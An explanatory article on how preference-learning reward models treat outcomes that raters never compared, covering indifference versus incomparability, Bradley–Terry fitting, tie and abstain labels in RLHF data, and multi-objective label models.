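# Silence and indifference in learned values: how AI systems treat outcomes that human feedback never compared

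## No comparison, indifference and incomparability

Many AI systems learn what people want from evidence such as a rater's choice between two chatbot answers, recordings of a driver's trips, or an objective an engineer wrote in advance. None of this evidence covers every *outcome*, which is anything the system could bring about and people could value, whether a state of the world, a course of events or a written response. Raters compare a tiny fraction of the answers a chatbot could give, good drivers seldom record a crash, and an engineer who assigned values to grass and gravel may never have thought of lava. The system will still reach outcomes its evidence doesn't cover, and it has to treat them as neutral, unknown or off-limits. Which treatment makes sense depends partly on why the evidence contains no preference.

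Much of the research on this problem uses the vocabulary of *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods in which a program acts, receives a number called the *reward* after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward it expects over time. The rule it uses to choose actions is its *policy*. Engineers can write the reward by hand, but Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) describe this as trial and error in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, because small mistakes in the numbers can change the behaviour a great deal. The usual alternative is to collect human comparisons and fit a *reward model* to them, which is a function that gives each outcome a number meant to reflect human preference. The policy is then trained to produce outcomes with high numbers. A reward model returns a number for every outcome, including those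 no person considered.

### Three kinds of missing preference

A dataset can show no preference between outcomes A and B for different reasons. One is *silence*, where nobody compared them, either directly or through other outcomes that would reveal their order. Another is *indifference*, where someone considered both and judged them equally good. A third is *incomparability*, where someone considered both and judged that neither is better, but that they are not equally good either.

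*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) uses two choices to distinguish indifference from incomparability. A person helping to design an automatic rule for a runaway trolley might be asked whether it should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and whether it should spare the person's mother or 1000 other people. In the first choice, nothing the person cares about favours either option. In the second, the wish to protect family conflicts strongly with the wish to save as many lives as possible. A person who has to answer both questions may pick arbitrarily both times, and the two answers will look alike in the data. But few people would mind a machine choosing at random in the first case, while more would object in the second.

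Silence means the evidence contains no comparison, whereas indifference and incomparability are judgements a person makes. Someone may have a very strong preference that nobody ever asked about. Asking ends the silence, but the pair may still be incomparable, because the person's settled answer may be "neither is better, and they aren't equal". Research papers don't always separate silence from incomparability. Drago and colleagues let a human expert label a pair as first better, second better, equivalent or incomparable. They note that the expert may choose "incomparable" because the data is incomplete or the request is ambiguous, or because the expert sees a real conflict between the alternatives, such as speed against safety in driving. Incomplete data is a case of silence, and only the conflict is incomparability in the strict sense.

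The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two items "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good. It reserves "incomparable" for the narrower case in which no positive relation of value holds between them. The broader term is more useful for a system that learns from people's answers, because incommensurable pairs produce the same answers whether or not they are also incomparable.

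### The small-improvement test

A person choosing between a week by the sea and a week of museums in Vienna cannot say which would be better. A small improvement to one option can help show whether this is indifference or incomparability. If the seaside hotel adds a free breakfast, the week by the sea is plainly better than it was. Had the two holidays been equally good, the breakfast should settle the choice, just as a ten-cent discount settles the choice between two identical cartons of milk. But most people who were torn before will still be torn, which means the holidays were not equally good to begin with.

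The reasoning relies on the fact that if A and B are equally good, anything better than A is also better than B. So anyone who accepts that A+ is better than A but denies that A+ is better than B must also deny that A and B are equally good. Since neither A nor B is better than the other, they must be incomparable.

The philosopher Joseph Raz made the argument well known in 1986 with the example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and Ruth Chang later named it the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage had hinted at a version about preferences in 1954, and Duncan Luce published one in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa.

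Economists long assumed that the preferences revealed by a person's choices cannot contain gaps of this kind, because the person always chooses something. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness by choices alone. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, restate the criterion that a person is indifferent between two options only if both stand in the same relation to every third option, so that any option that beats or loses to one does the same against the other. The sea week with breakfast is a convenient third option because everybody knows in advance how it compares with one of the pair.

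This test has two limits that matter for machine learning. First, it needs comparisons with third options, so a dataset that only compares A with B cannot be used to distinguish indifference from incomparability, even if it repeats that comparison many times. Second, it works cleanly only if people choose without error, and real raters often make mistakes. Ok and Tserenjigmid consider someone who picks x over y 99 times out of 100. A criterion based only on whether an option is ever chosen could count x and y as tied, though it is far more natural to suppose that the person prefers x and sometimes chooses y by mistake.

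### One number for every outcome

Giving two outcomes the same score whenever there is no preference between them can contradict preferences that do exist. In the holiday example, there is no preference between the sea week and Vienna, so they get the same score. There is also no preference between the sea week with breakfast and Vienna, so those two get the same score as well. Whatever numbers are used, the sea week then scores the same with breakfast as without, even though everyone agrees that breakfast makes it better.

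The same problem arises whenever one outcome is preferred to another and a third has no preference relation to either. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives the example of two people who share a pizza and accept a change of topping only if both like it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either one. If "no preference" were scored as equality, anchovy would score the same as both mushroom and pepperoni, so mushroom and pepperoni would also score the same, even though both people prefer pepperoni.

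Most reward models do not assign scores by this crude rule. They fit them statistically, usually with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of preferring one outcome to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Writing r(A) for the score of A, the formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is a logistic curve. Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of one point raises the chance to about 73% and a lead of three points to about 95%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A closely related model extends the idea from comparisons to actions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls it the most common model of choice in the field. In this model, the probability of an action grows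 exponentially with its expected value, and another parameter sets how noisy the person's choices are, from wholly random to never wrong.

The formula can represent noise but not incomparability. Suppose raters prefer the sea week with breakfast to the plain one 95% of the time, but split evenly when comparing either sea week with Vienna. Fitting the 95% figure requires a gap of about three points between the two sea weeks, while fitting the even splits requires both to score the same as Vienna. If each pair has equally many comparisons, the best statistical fit puts Vienna midway between the two sea weeks. The model then understates the preference for breakfast, predicting that it wins only 79% of the time. It also predicts two preferences that raters did not have, for Vienna over the plain sea week and for the sea week with breakfast over Vienna, each by 66% to 34%.

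Flanigan and Si prove a general version of this point. Models of the Bradley–Terry type correspond exactly to the special case of their framework in which all the evidence for and against an option is reduced to a single score difference, and any indecision becomes random noise between decisive answers. Silence is a different problem, because an outcome that was never compared does not enter the formula. The data therefore don't constrain its score, which must come from another source.

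### The completeness axiom

The assumption behind single scores has a name in decision theory. The *completeness axiom* holds that for any two outcomes, a person either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent. It is one of four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the result that a rational agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single number, its utility. (The other three require that preferences be transitive, that they vary smoothly with probabilities, and that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles leave their order unchanged.)

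Completeness has always had doubters, including von Neumann and Morgenstern. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, rebuilt utility theory without it. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, in a passage that Lederman (2023) quotes at length in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Aumann wrote that the other axioms are also inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but that completeness is hard to accept even as an ideal. He questioned whether rationality requires anyone to rank every conceivable pair of gambles.

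The traditional defence of assuming completeness is that people do eventually choose. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that Savage had already seen how hard it is to separate indifference from incompleteness, and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is automatically complete because strict preference never runs both ways, so of any two options at least one is not preferred to the other. But what people choose when they must act gives a machine little evidence of how they value the options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that confusing incomparability with indifference leads to errors. A person who must choose between incomparable options may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and a system that assumes completeness will then classify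 the person as irrational.

Experimental evidence also supports gaps in preferences. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), subjects could put off a decision instead of choosing. Some deferred in ways that departed from the standard theory. For most of them, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained the departure better than ordinary rational choice did.

A more serious defence is that agents with incomplete preferences can lose out. Suppose someone has the sea week with breakfast. Vienna is incomparable with it, so they may swap. The plain sea week is incomparable with Vienna, so they may swap again. They have now lost a breakfast that they would pay to get back. Johan Gustafsson bases an argument for completeness on such sequences. Elliott Thornley replied that the loss depends on how the agent chooses, and that it can refuse any offer worse than something it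 turned down earlier. Under that rule, someone who gave up the sea week with breakfast would decline the plain one. Sami Petersen has formalised the rule, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who review the exchange, conclude that rationality does not require completeness.

Wentworth and Lorell think the gaps will tend to close anyway. Their two pizza eaters could both gain by agreeing in advance to stop vetoing some trades, with probabilities chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before but sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. The argument depends on their agreeing about which trades are likely to come up, and on other conditions that Wentworth and Lorell list as open problems. Even if it succeeds, it shows only how an agent under pressure to perform would change itself, and a person's values may still have gaps.

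Some philosophers deny that incomparability exists. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue from the logic of words like "better" and "taller" that if two things can be assessed on some scale, one is always at least as high on it as the other. Some of their arguments rest on the principle that anything good is better than anything not good, and Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to these in *In defense of value incomparability*. Others hold that "better" is vague, with borderline cases, like "bald", or that one holiday is better and the traveller doesn't know which.

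This dispute matters less for a learning system than one might expect. On every view, people will still say that breakfast doesn't settle the choice, and equal scores will misdescribe their answers. The views differ on what further evidence could achieve. More information may reveal a ranking if that is all the traveller lacks, but if the holidays are incomparable, no ranking exists, and a system that keeps asking until it gets one will have created that ranking itself.

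### Three defaults

A *default* is how a method treats an outcome that its evidence does not cover. Designers sometimes choose it deliberately, but more often it follows from a technical choice made for another reason, such as which number a program uses to fill empty entries in a table.

Under the *neutral* default, the system gives the outcome an ordinary fixed value, often zero, and neither seeks nor avoids it for its own sake, so silence is treated as indifference. Under the *unknown* default, the system keeps several possible values open. The standard tool for this is a *posterior*, the probabilities that the system assigns to the possible reward functions given the evidence. The posterior concentrates on a few similar functions where people have supplied many comparisons, but where they have supplied none, functions that assign very different values to an outcome can all remain probable.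 Under the *off-limits* default, the system avoids the outcome unless there is some evidence in its favour, either because a rule forbids it or because the method scores it so low that other options nearly always score higher.

The unknown default is often the most accurate of the three ways to treat silence. But an ordinary posterior treats each outcome as having one correct score, about which the system only lacks information. This is a poor fit for the case of the mother and the 1000 people, where a person may know all the relevant facts and still have no ranking.

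### What a system believes and how it decides

Calling an outcome unknown describes a system's belief, but the system's behaviour also depends on the rule that turns its beliefs into actions. The same belief can lead to opposite actions under different rules.

A household robot finds a box of old papers while tidying, and nobody has told it anything about old papers. Its posterior gives a 90% chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 points, and a 10% chance that they are somebody's letters, in which case throwing them out is worth −80. Leaving the box alone is worth 0 either way. The expected value of throwing it out is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1, so a robot that maximises expected reward throws it out. It would do the same if it were certain that disposal was worth exactly 1 point, so its accurate representation of its own uncertainty makes no difference to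 its choice.

With the same posterior, a *pessimistic* decision rule makes the robot leave the box where it is. The rule scores an uncertain outcome near the low end of its plausible values, here −80, so leaving the box alone scores much higher. The robot therefore behaves as though the outcome were off-limits, even though its posterior only represents the outcome's value as unknown.

Giving the robot another option can also change the result, even under the same rule. Suppose the robot can ask the owner, who knows the answer. With 90% probability the owner says to go ahead, for 10 points, and otherwise the box stays, for zero. Asking raises the average from 1 to 9, so a robot that maximises expected reward will ask as long as the interruption loses it fewer than 8 points. The second robot is certain of its 1 point, so it expects to gain nothing by asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove a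 related result for a game between a robot and a person who sometimes errs: the robot will remain under the person's supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the person wants, rather than relying on a single best guess. So uncertainty can affect what a system that maximises averages does, but only if the system can act on what it might learn.

Averaging causes a separate problem when outcomes are incomparable. Lederman imagines a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Depending on a coin toss, the consumer either gains four apples and loses two oranges, or gains four oranges and loses two apples. The average result is a gain of one of each, a clear improvement. Yet the consumer prefers neither possible result to keeping what they have. Lederman argues that the expectation "forgets" how the gains and losses combine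 in each result. For example, a toss between gaining four of each fruit and losing two of each has the same average.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two standards for choosing between outcomes that an agent knows perfectly well but that are incomparable, such as a holiday by the sea and one in Vienna. Under *optimisation*, the agent may choose an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative, which rules out both holidays. Under *maximisation*, in the economist Amartya Sen's sense, the agent may choose any option as long as no alternative is better, which permits either. A system with one score per outcome can follow neither standard, because its scores will nearly always put one holiday ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that such a system could also advise people on larger matters, such as whether to stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or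 emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom, and reliably steer them towards one option before they had formed a preference.

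## The "can't compare" button in preference collection

A rater who cannot rank two outcomes needs a way to say so, because the buttons on the screen determine what reaches the training data. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) included such a button in an early and influential system, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari game players on human comparisons instead of a hand-written reward. Raters watched two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The instructions reserved "tie" for clips that looked about the same, and "can't tell" for clips that raters did not understand or found hard to evaluate. Atari raters had to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused.

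The instructions also settled many hard comparisons in advance. For a hopping robot, moving to the right came first, and height mattered only if the two clips were roughly equal on that. For a robot arm reaching towards a dot, staying at a middling distance throughout counted as better than being near for part of the clip and far for part of it. Rules like these leave little room for incomparability, because the researchers have already decided the trade-offs. Other rules dealt with missing information. If an Atari clip began after the player had died, raters could treat it as average play, a neutral default for something they hadn't seen.

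### What each label does in training

Christiano and colleagues stored each answer as two weights, one for each clip, that add up to one. The preferred clip got all the weight, or each clip got half if the answer was "tie". They left pairs marked "can't tell" out of the database.

Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the answers. Let P be the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater prefers A to B, and let μ be the weight stored for A. Then

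loss = −μ log P − (1 − μ) log(1 − P)

The slope of this loss with respect to the score gap r(A) − r(B) is P − μ. Training moves the gap against the slope, so a positive slope shrinks A's lead. Suppose the model scores A two points above B, which makes P about 0.88.

| Rater's answer | Weight on A | Slope | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 1 | −0.12 | grows a little |
| B is better | 0 | 0.88 | shrinks a lot |
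| Tie | 0.5 | 0.38 | shrinks |
| Can't tell | none | none | none |

Training on a tie label pushes the two scores together until they are equal. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which weakens the push at this gap size to about 0.24. A deleted pair has no effect on the gap, which stays where other comparisons have set it.

Deleting a comparison therefore does less damage than labeling it a tie when the outcomes are incomparable. In the holiday example, labeling the two comparisons with Vienna as ties would make the model understate the preference for breakfast, just as even splits did. Deleting them lets the model fit that preference exactly, but the remaining answers don't constrain Vienna's score.

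### What deletion loses

Once a "can't compare" response is deleted, a pair that a rater studied but could not rank looks the same as a pair nobody ever saw. Drago and colleagues object that the inability to decide is informative because it shows where objectives conflict. For example, someone designing a self-driving car would want to know that raters can't choose when one trip is faster and the other is safer.

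Deleting "can't tell" answers can also waste raters' time. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the data and sent raters the pairs of clips on which those models disagreed most. A deleted answer doesn't reduce that disagreement, so the selection rule may keep proposing similar pairs. This is reasonable if the next clips might be clearer, but they are unlikely to help a rater who is torn between two objectives.

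Discarding "can't tell" answers can also make people look more decisive than they are. Evidence that discarding ties has this effect comes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two chatbots. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that when two chatbots were nearly level on decisive votes, the median share of ties was 21.1%, and that ties became rarer as the margin between chatbots grew. Analysts who drop ties therefore drop them mostly from the closest contests, and overestimate how easily votes can separate the two chatbots. Dropping "can't tell" answers could have a similar effect if they also cluster in particular kinds of comparison.

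### Forced choices

Many later datasets offer only two buttons, so a rater with no preference has to pick something. A common assumption is that such a rater picks either one with equal probability. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) adopts this assumption for raters who first report a tie and then have to name a winner. If this assumption holds, forced choice does little systematic harm. In the table above, the slope for a tie, 0.38, is exactly halfway between the slopes for the two clear choices, so many random picks have the same average effect as a tie label. However, random picks add noise, so more answers are needed for the same precision.

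Forced choice hides the reason for an even split. If 50 of 100 raters choose A and 50 choose B, half may strongly prefer each answer, or nobody may have a preference and everyone may have guessed. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), which also assumes that guessing works like a fair coin and describes this as a deliberate modelling choice, considers two remedies. One is to ask the same rater the same question twice. Raters with firm preferences will repeat their answers, while those who are guessing will contradict themselves about half the time. The other is an abstain button, which lets raters show directly that they have no preference.

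When people are forced to choose between incomparable options, their choices need not split evenly. Benavoli and colleagues model a person who has two separate utilities and, when forced to choose, combines them using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose answer A is 4 points more helpful than answer B but 4 points less safe. The person picks A whenever helpfulness gets more than half the weight. If that weight averages 0.55 and typically varies by about 0.1, the person picks A roughly 69% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, 69% corresponds to a lead of 0.8 points, so the reward model represents a serious conflict between two values as a slight advantage for A.

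The same person would be almost perfectly consistent if A were both more helpful and safer. The apparent noise comes from the trade-off and makes a rational person look error-prone. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, in that case, a robot certain of the person's utilities never gains by letting the person decide. If the person can instead report that options are incomparable, and the robot represents each utility separately, letting a rational person decide is never a dominated option.

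Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment procedures are "flawed from the start". This conclusion goes further than their proof, which concerns a robot with no uncertainty. Even when people are forced to answer, their uncertain robot sometimes does best by deferring. But some behavioural evidence supports the premise that forcing people to choose makes their answers less consistent. Drago and colleagues point out that in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, people who could defer were more consistent than people who had to choose.

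Another proposal keeps the two buttons and times the answers. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model from psychology in which evidence builds up until it crosses a boundary and triggers a choice, so weak preferences tend to produce slow answers. Adding response times makes it possible to estimate the average preference of a varied group of anonymous raters, which choices alone do not determine. The method assumes that all raters are equally cautious. It also seems unlikely to identify incomparability, since a person may answer slowly either because the options are nearly equal or because they conflict.

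### Abstention recorded as a tie

*When Labelers Stay Silent*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, lets labellers decline to choose and treats this as declaring a tie. It does this because many pairs in standard benchmarks differ too little in quality for labellers to tell them apart. The method models ties explicitly during training and sorts them into "Both-Good" and "Both-Bad", so that the system learns to move towards the good answers and away from the bad ones. With ties modelled, labels from small AI models produced better alignment than forced choices by larger language models or human experts. The method can also recover ties from existing benchmarks without relabelling.

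That is good evidence for allowing ties between answers of nearly equal quality. Whether abstention always means a tie is a separate question, which the small-improvement test can check. Suppose a rater abstains between answers A and B, and an editor then corrects an error in A. If the rater clearly prefers the corrected A to the original but still abstains between it and B, the first abstention cannot have meant that A and B were exactly equal.

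Limited perception can produce the same pattern, however. Suppose a rater notices a difference only when it exceeds one point, and the original scores 0, the corrected version 1.4 and B 0.7. The rater notices the correction but can't distinguish B from either version. A larger improvement can help tell the two explanations apart. If B is indistinguishable from the original, it scores at most one point above it, so the rater would notice that a version more than two points better than the original also beats B. If the rater still abstains from comparing that version with B, poor perception on a single scale can't be the explanation, and incomparability becomes much more plausible.

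The harm a tie label does depends on whether the rater failed to notice a difference between the answers or the answers are incomparable. In the first case, equal scores are wrong by one point at most. In the second, the label has a quite different effect, which an experiment with deliberate ties helps explain. In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) had a small language model choose between hotels. In the training data, features that matter, such as a hotel's rating, were correlated with irrelevant ones, such as its street number. After ordinary training, the model relied on the irrelevant features and did badly once the correlation disappeared or reversed. It did much better when the researchers added pairs of equal true value. If two hotels are equally good but have different street numbers, the model can fit the tie only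 by ignoring street numbers.

The same reasoning applies to an answer that is 4 points more helpful but 4 points less safe than its rival. A model that adds up the two qualities can fit a tie only by giving a point of helpfulness the same weight as a point of safety. If the rater also abstains when an answer is 4 points more helpful but only 2 points less safe, fitting that tie requires safety to count double. Training on both tie labels will settle on some rate of exchange in between, even though the rater declined to give one.

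More elaborate tie models do not avoid this problem. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied DPO, which trains a language model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the language model worse at its tasks. This loss disappeared when they replaced the Bradley–Terry formula with two older ones, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, that give a tie its own probability. Using previously discarded pairs as ties then improved results in translation and mathematical reasoning. But in Davidson's formula a tie is most likely when the scores are equal, so a tie label still pulls them together. When the scores are two points apart, the pull is about 0.29 if equal options are as likely to tie as either is to win, and it is weaker if raters declare ties more freely.

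Tie buttons record several kinds of judgement. Under the annotation guidelines in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), annotators should choose a tie when two responses are similarly strong, similarly weak, or have advantages that cancel out, but not when they are merely uncertain and one response has a clear advantage. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gives annotators a separate tie button, but its fourth label covers both "both bad", which is a judgement of quality, and "cannot judge", which is not. Psychologists have found that people also put off choices for different reasons. According to Drago and colleagues, Tversky and Shafir showed in 1992 that people defer more often when options conflict, and Dhar showed in 1997 that they also do so when options are similarly attractive.

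### Four labels and several scores

Drago and colleagues keep "equivalent" and "incomparable" apart and train on both. They replace the single score with one score per objective. For two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be A's lead over B on each. Every label then gets a strength:

- A better: (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- B better: −(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- Equivalent: α
- Incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂| / √2 + β

The probability of a label is the exponential of its strength divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four strengths. The constants α and β represent how readily the expert generally calls pairs equivalent or incomparable, and γ sets the sensitivity to conflict. With a single objective and no "incomparable" label, the formula reduces to Davidson's. Removing the "equivalent" label as well gives the Bradley–Terry model.

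Suppose the objectives are speed and safety in driving, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. The model gives these probabilities, rounded to the nearest per cent:

| Trip A compared with trip B | A better | B better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed, same safety | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 4 points faster, 4 points safer | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| 4 points faster, 4 points less safe | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |

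A model that only added up the two objectives would treat the first and last rows alike, since A's total lead is zero in both. The four-label model also passes the small-improvement test. If trip A becomes one point faster, it is better than it was, yet the chance that the expert calls the trips incomparable rises from 78% to 83%.

This flexibility makes training harder. The Bradley–Terry loss is *convex* (bowl-shaped) in the score gap, so a method that keeps going downhill will not get stuck in a false minimum. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases can have a convex loss for every label. In the example, if the expert calls a pair incomparable, the loss is 0.25 when A is 4 points faster and 4 points less safe, and also when A is 4 points slower and 4 points safer. Halfway between these two solutions, the trips are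 identical and the loss is 1.74, whereas a convex loss could be no higher than 0.25 there.

Training may therefore stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. Drago and colleagues prove a bound for such solutions, but it includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data. They give a procedure that finds the best overall solution for two objectives, but leave open how to find it for three.

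Even perfect training would leave some things undetermined. Given sufficiently varied comparisons, the four labels determine the sum of the objectives but not the size of the conflict between them, because doubling the disagreement while halving γ produces the same answers. The labels also don't identify which objective is which. With two objectives, the model may swap "speed" and "safety", and with three or more, the objectives can be rotated into one another in infinitely many ways without changing any prediction. The designer must also know the number of objectives in advance.

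With two objectives, and the conflict sensitivity set at least as high as the expert's, the method can still find policies that no alternative beats on both speed and safety, though it may miss some of them. A system can then offer people a range of these policies instead of imposing one compromise. These mathematical guarantees assume that the expert behaves as the formula prescribes and that each objective is a weighted sum of known features.

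### When deletion or a forced choice makes sense

In the four-label model, incomparability comes from conflict, but Christiano and colleagues were dealing with a visibility problem. Their instructions warned that a pendulum would often be off the side of the screen. A rater who presses "can't tell" because there is nothing to see has made no judgement about value, so deleting the pair is correct. Labelling it "incomparable" in the four-label model would suggest a conflict that does not exist. The constant β can account for such answers only if they are about equally common for all pairs, which is doubtful when they depend on where the pendulum is.

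Deleting "can't compare" answers also takes little work, because it keeps a single score and a simple loss. It worked well on tasks whose instructions had already settled most trade-offs. With 700 human answers, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the performance of robots trained on the true reward.

The advantage of forced choice is that it can recover preferences too weak for people to notice. If A's true lead is 0.2 points, raters who must choose will pick it about 55% of the time, and a thousand answers are enough to reveal the lead. If they all press "tie" instead, the two options will appear exactly equal. In tests for an audio system, *SAM Audio* (2025) found that asking for a preference as a tie-breaker, alongside separate scores for each output, improved agreement between raters and made close comparisons more sensitive. The combined procedure took about two minutes per item,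 compared with one minute for comparisons alone. Agreement is weaker evidence when values conflict, since raters may all be falling back on the same easy criterion, such as length.

People also vary widely in how often they use tie buttons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual annotators declared ties in between 0% and 25.7% of comparisons, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. The study interprets this as a sign that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. It could also mean that some annotators admit to doubts that others suppress. AI judges may hardly use the button. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) tested AI models on pairs of speech recordings and found that they tended to pick a winner when the correct answer was a tie. For emphasis and speaking style, they recognised fewer than 20% of ties. Replacing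 human raters with such models can bring back forced choice even when the interface allows ties.

Adding response options will not guarantee that people's answers reflect settled values. In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues cite sixty years of research showing that people give answers without holding an opinion, or construct a preference on the spot from cues in the question. They say this is common for the value judgements that matter most in alignment. A "can't compare" button would let some of these people honestly decline to choose, though others might press it just to finish sooner.

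Deleting "can't compare" responses is harder to justify for chatbot answers than for robot clips, because the rater can usually read both answers in full. A rater who still can't choose may lack the knowledge to judge a medical claim, for instance, or may be torn between a frank answer and a kind one. One more button would let raters distinguish these cases. A doctor could then resolve the medical comparison, while the frank and kind answers could stay unranked.

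## The score a reward model gives to an outcome nobody compared

A reward model trained on raters' choices will give each of two answers a score even if the raters never ranked them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten publicly available reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies as an answer. Tokens are the words and word fragments from which language models build text, and each vocabulary held about 128,000 or 256,000 of them, including emoji, blank spaces and scraps of computer code. One model scored "freedom" highest and the code fragment ".assertFalse" lowest.

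Raters almost certainly compared only a few of these answers, so most of the scores must come from something other than direct comparison. That source is easiest to find in a simpler model that stores a separate score for each outcome.

### The comparison graph

A dataset of comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each outcome and a line between any two outcomes that somebody compared. Outcomes linked by lines, directly or through others, form a connected group. Adding the same constant to every score in a group does not change the Bradley–Terry model's predictions about that group. If the whole dataset is one group, the constant is harmless, and statisticians set it by a convention such as making the scores sum to zero. If there are several groups, each has its own constant, and the data contain no evidence about which group is better.

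Even within a connected group, the best-fitting scores may not be finite. Ford proved the exact condition in 1957, and Han, Luo and Xu (2026) restate it in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. Finite, unique scores exist if and only if a chain of observed wins leads from every outcome in the group to every other. With only two outcomes, each must have won at least once. If C beats D ten times out of ten, a larger gap between their scores always fits better, so no finite gap fits best.

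Some links between outcomes are also stronger than others. Han and colleagues bound the error in an estimated gap, and part of their bound grows with the square root of the *effective resistance* between the two outcomes, a quantity from circuit theory. Each comparison counts as a one-ohm resistor. If raters compared two outcomes directly 100 times, the resistance between them is 0.01 ohms. If the only link is a chain of ten steps with 100 comparisons at each, the resistance is 0.1 ohms, and this part of the bound is about three times as large. If no chain of comparisons connects the two outcomes, the resistance is infinite.

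### Five outcomes in three groups

Suppose that A beats B 75% of the time and C beats D 90% of the time. Nobody compared either member of the first pair with either member of the second, and nobody compared E with anything. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds of winning:

- r(A) − r(B) = log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10
- r(C) − r(D) = log(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

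The data determine only these two gaps. The fit would be equally good if A were 100 points above or below C.

The program still has to give each outcome a particular score. One common technique adds a small penalty on the size of the scores, such as a small multiple of the sum of their squares. The penalty hardly changes the gap within each pair, but it is lowest when the pair is centred on zero, so A gets 0.55 and B gets −0.55, while C gets 1.10 and D gets −1.10. E appears in no comparison, so only the penalty affects its score, and the penalty is lowest when that score is 0.

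The system now ranks all five outcomes in the order C, A, E, B, D. It predicts that people would choose C over A 63% of the time, and E over B equally often, though no human judged either pair. C ranks above A only because raters preferred it to its own alternative by a wider margin. But they may have compared a mediocre C with a dreadful answer and an excellent A with one almost as good. E might be better or worse than all the others. E's score of zero is the neutral default, produced by a term meant to keep the numbers small.

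A different convention would change the ranking. If the engineer sets the loser of each pair to zero and leaves E at zero too, E ties with B instead of beating it. The strength of the penalty can also change C's lead over A. If C beat D in all ten of their comparisons, only the penalty would keep the gap between their scores finite. Multiplying the sum of squares by 0.1 would give a gap of about 3.4, and multiplying it by 0.01 would give about 5.2. A few comparisons between A and C would fix the position of the two pairs relative to each other, but E's score would still be arbitrary.

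Datasets for training chatbots look much like this example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes raters comparing two answers to the same prompt, so no comparison links answers to different prompts. For *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) built an experimental dataset with 300 separate pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts, or roughly 300,000 unconnected pairs. A model with a separate score for each answer could learn which answer won in each pair, but it would give every new answer a score of zero.

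### How a neural network fills the gaps

Practical reward models calculate each score from *features* of the prompt and the answer. In the usual construction, as Liu and colleagues describe it, engineers take a pretrained language model, which turns the text into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in one widely used model), and replace its last layer with one that multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results. The reward model can then rank two answers through the features they share, even if no chain of comparisons connects them.

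Suppose there are only two features, the length of an answer and whether it cites a source. A and B are equally long, but A cites a source, so a citation must be worth 1.10 points. C is 200 words longer than D and otherwise the same, so each 100 words must also be worth 1.10 points. These weights fit both gaps exactly, and they also give E a score, which depends on its length.

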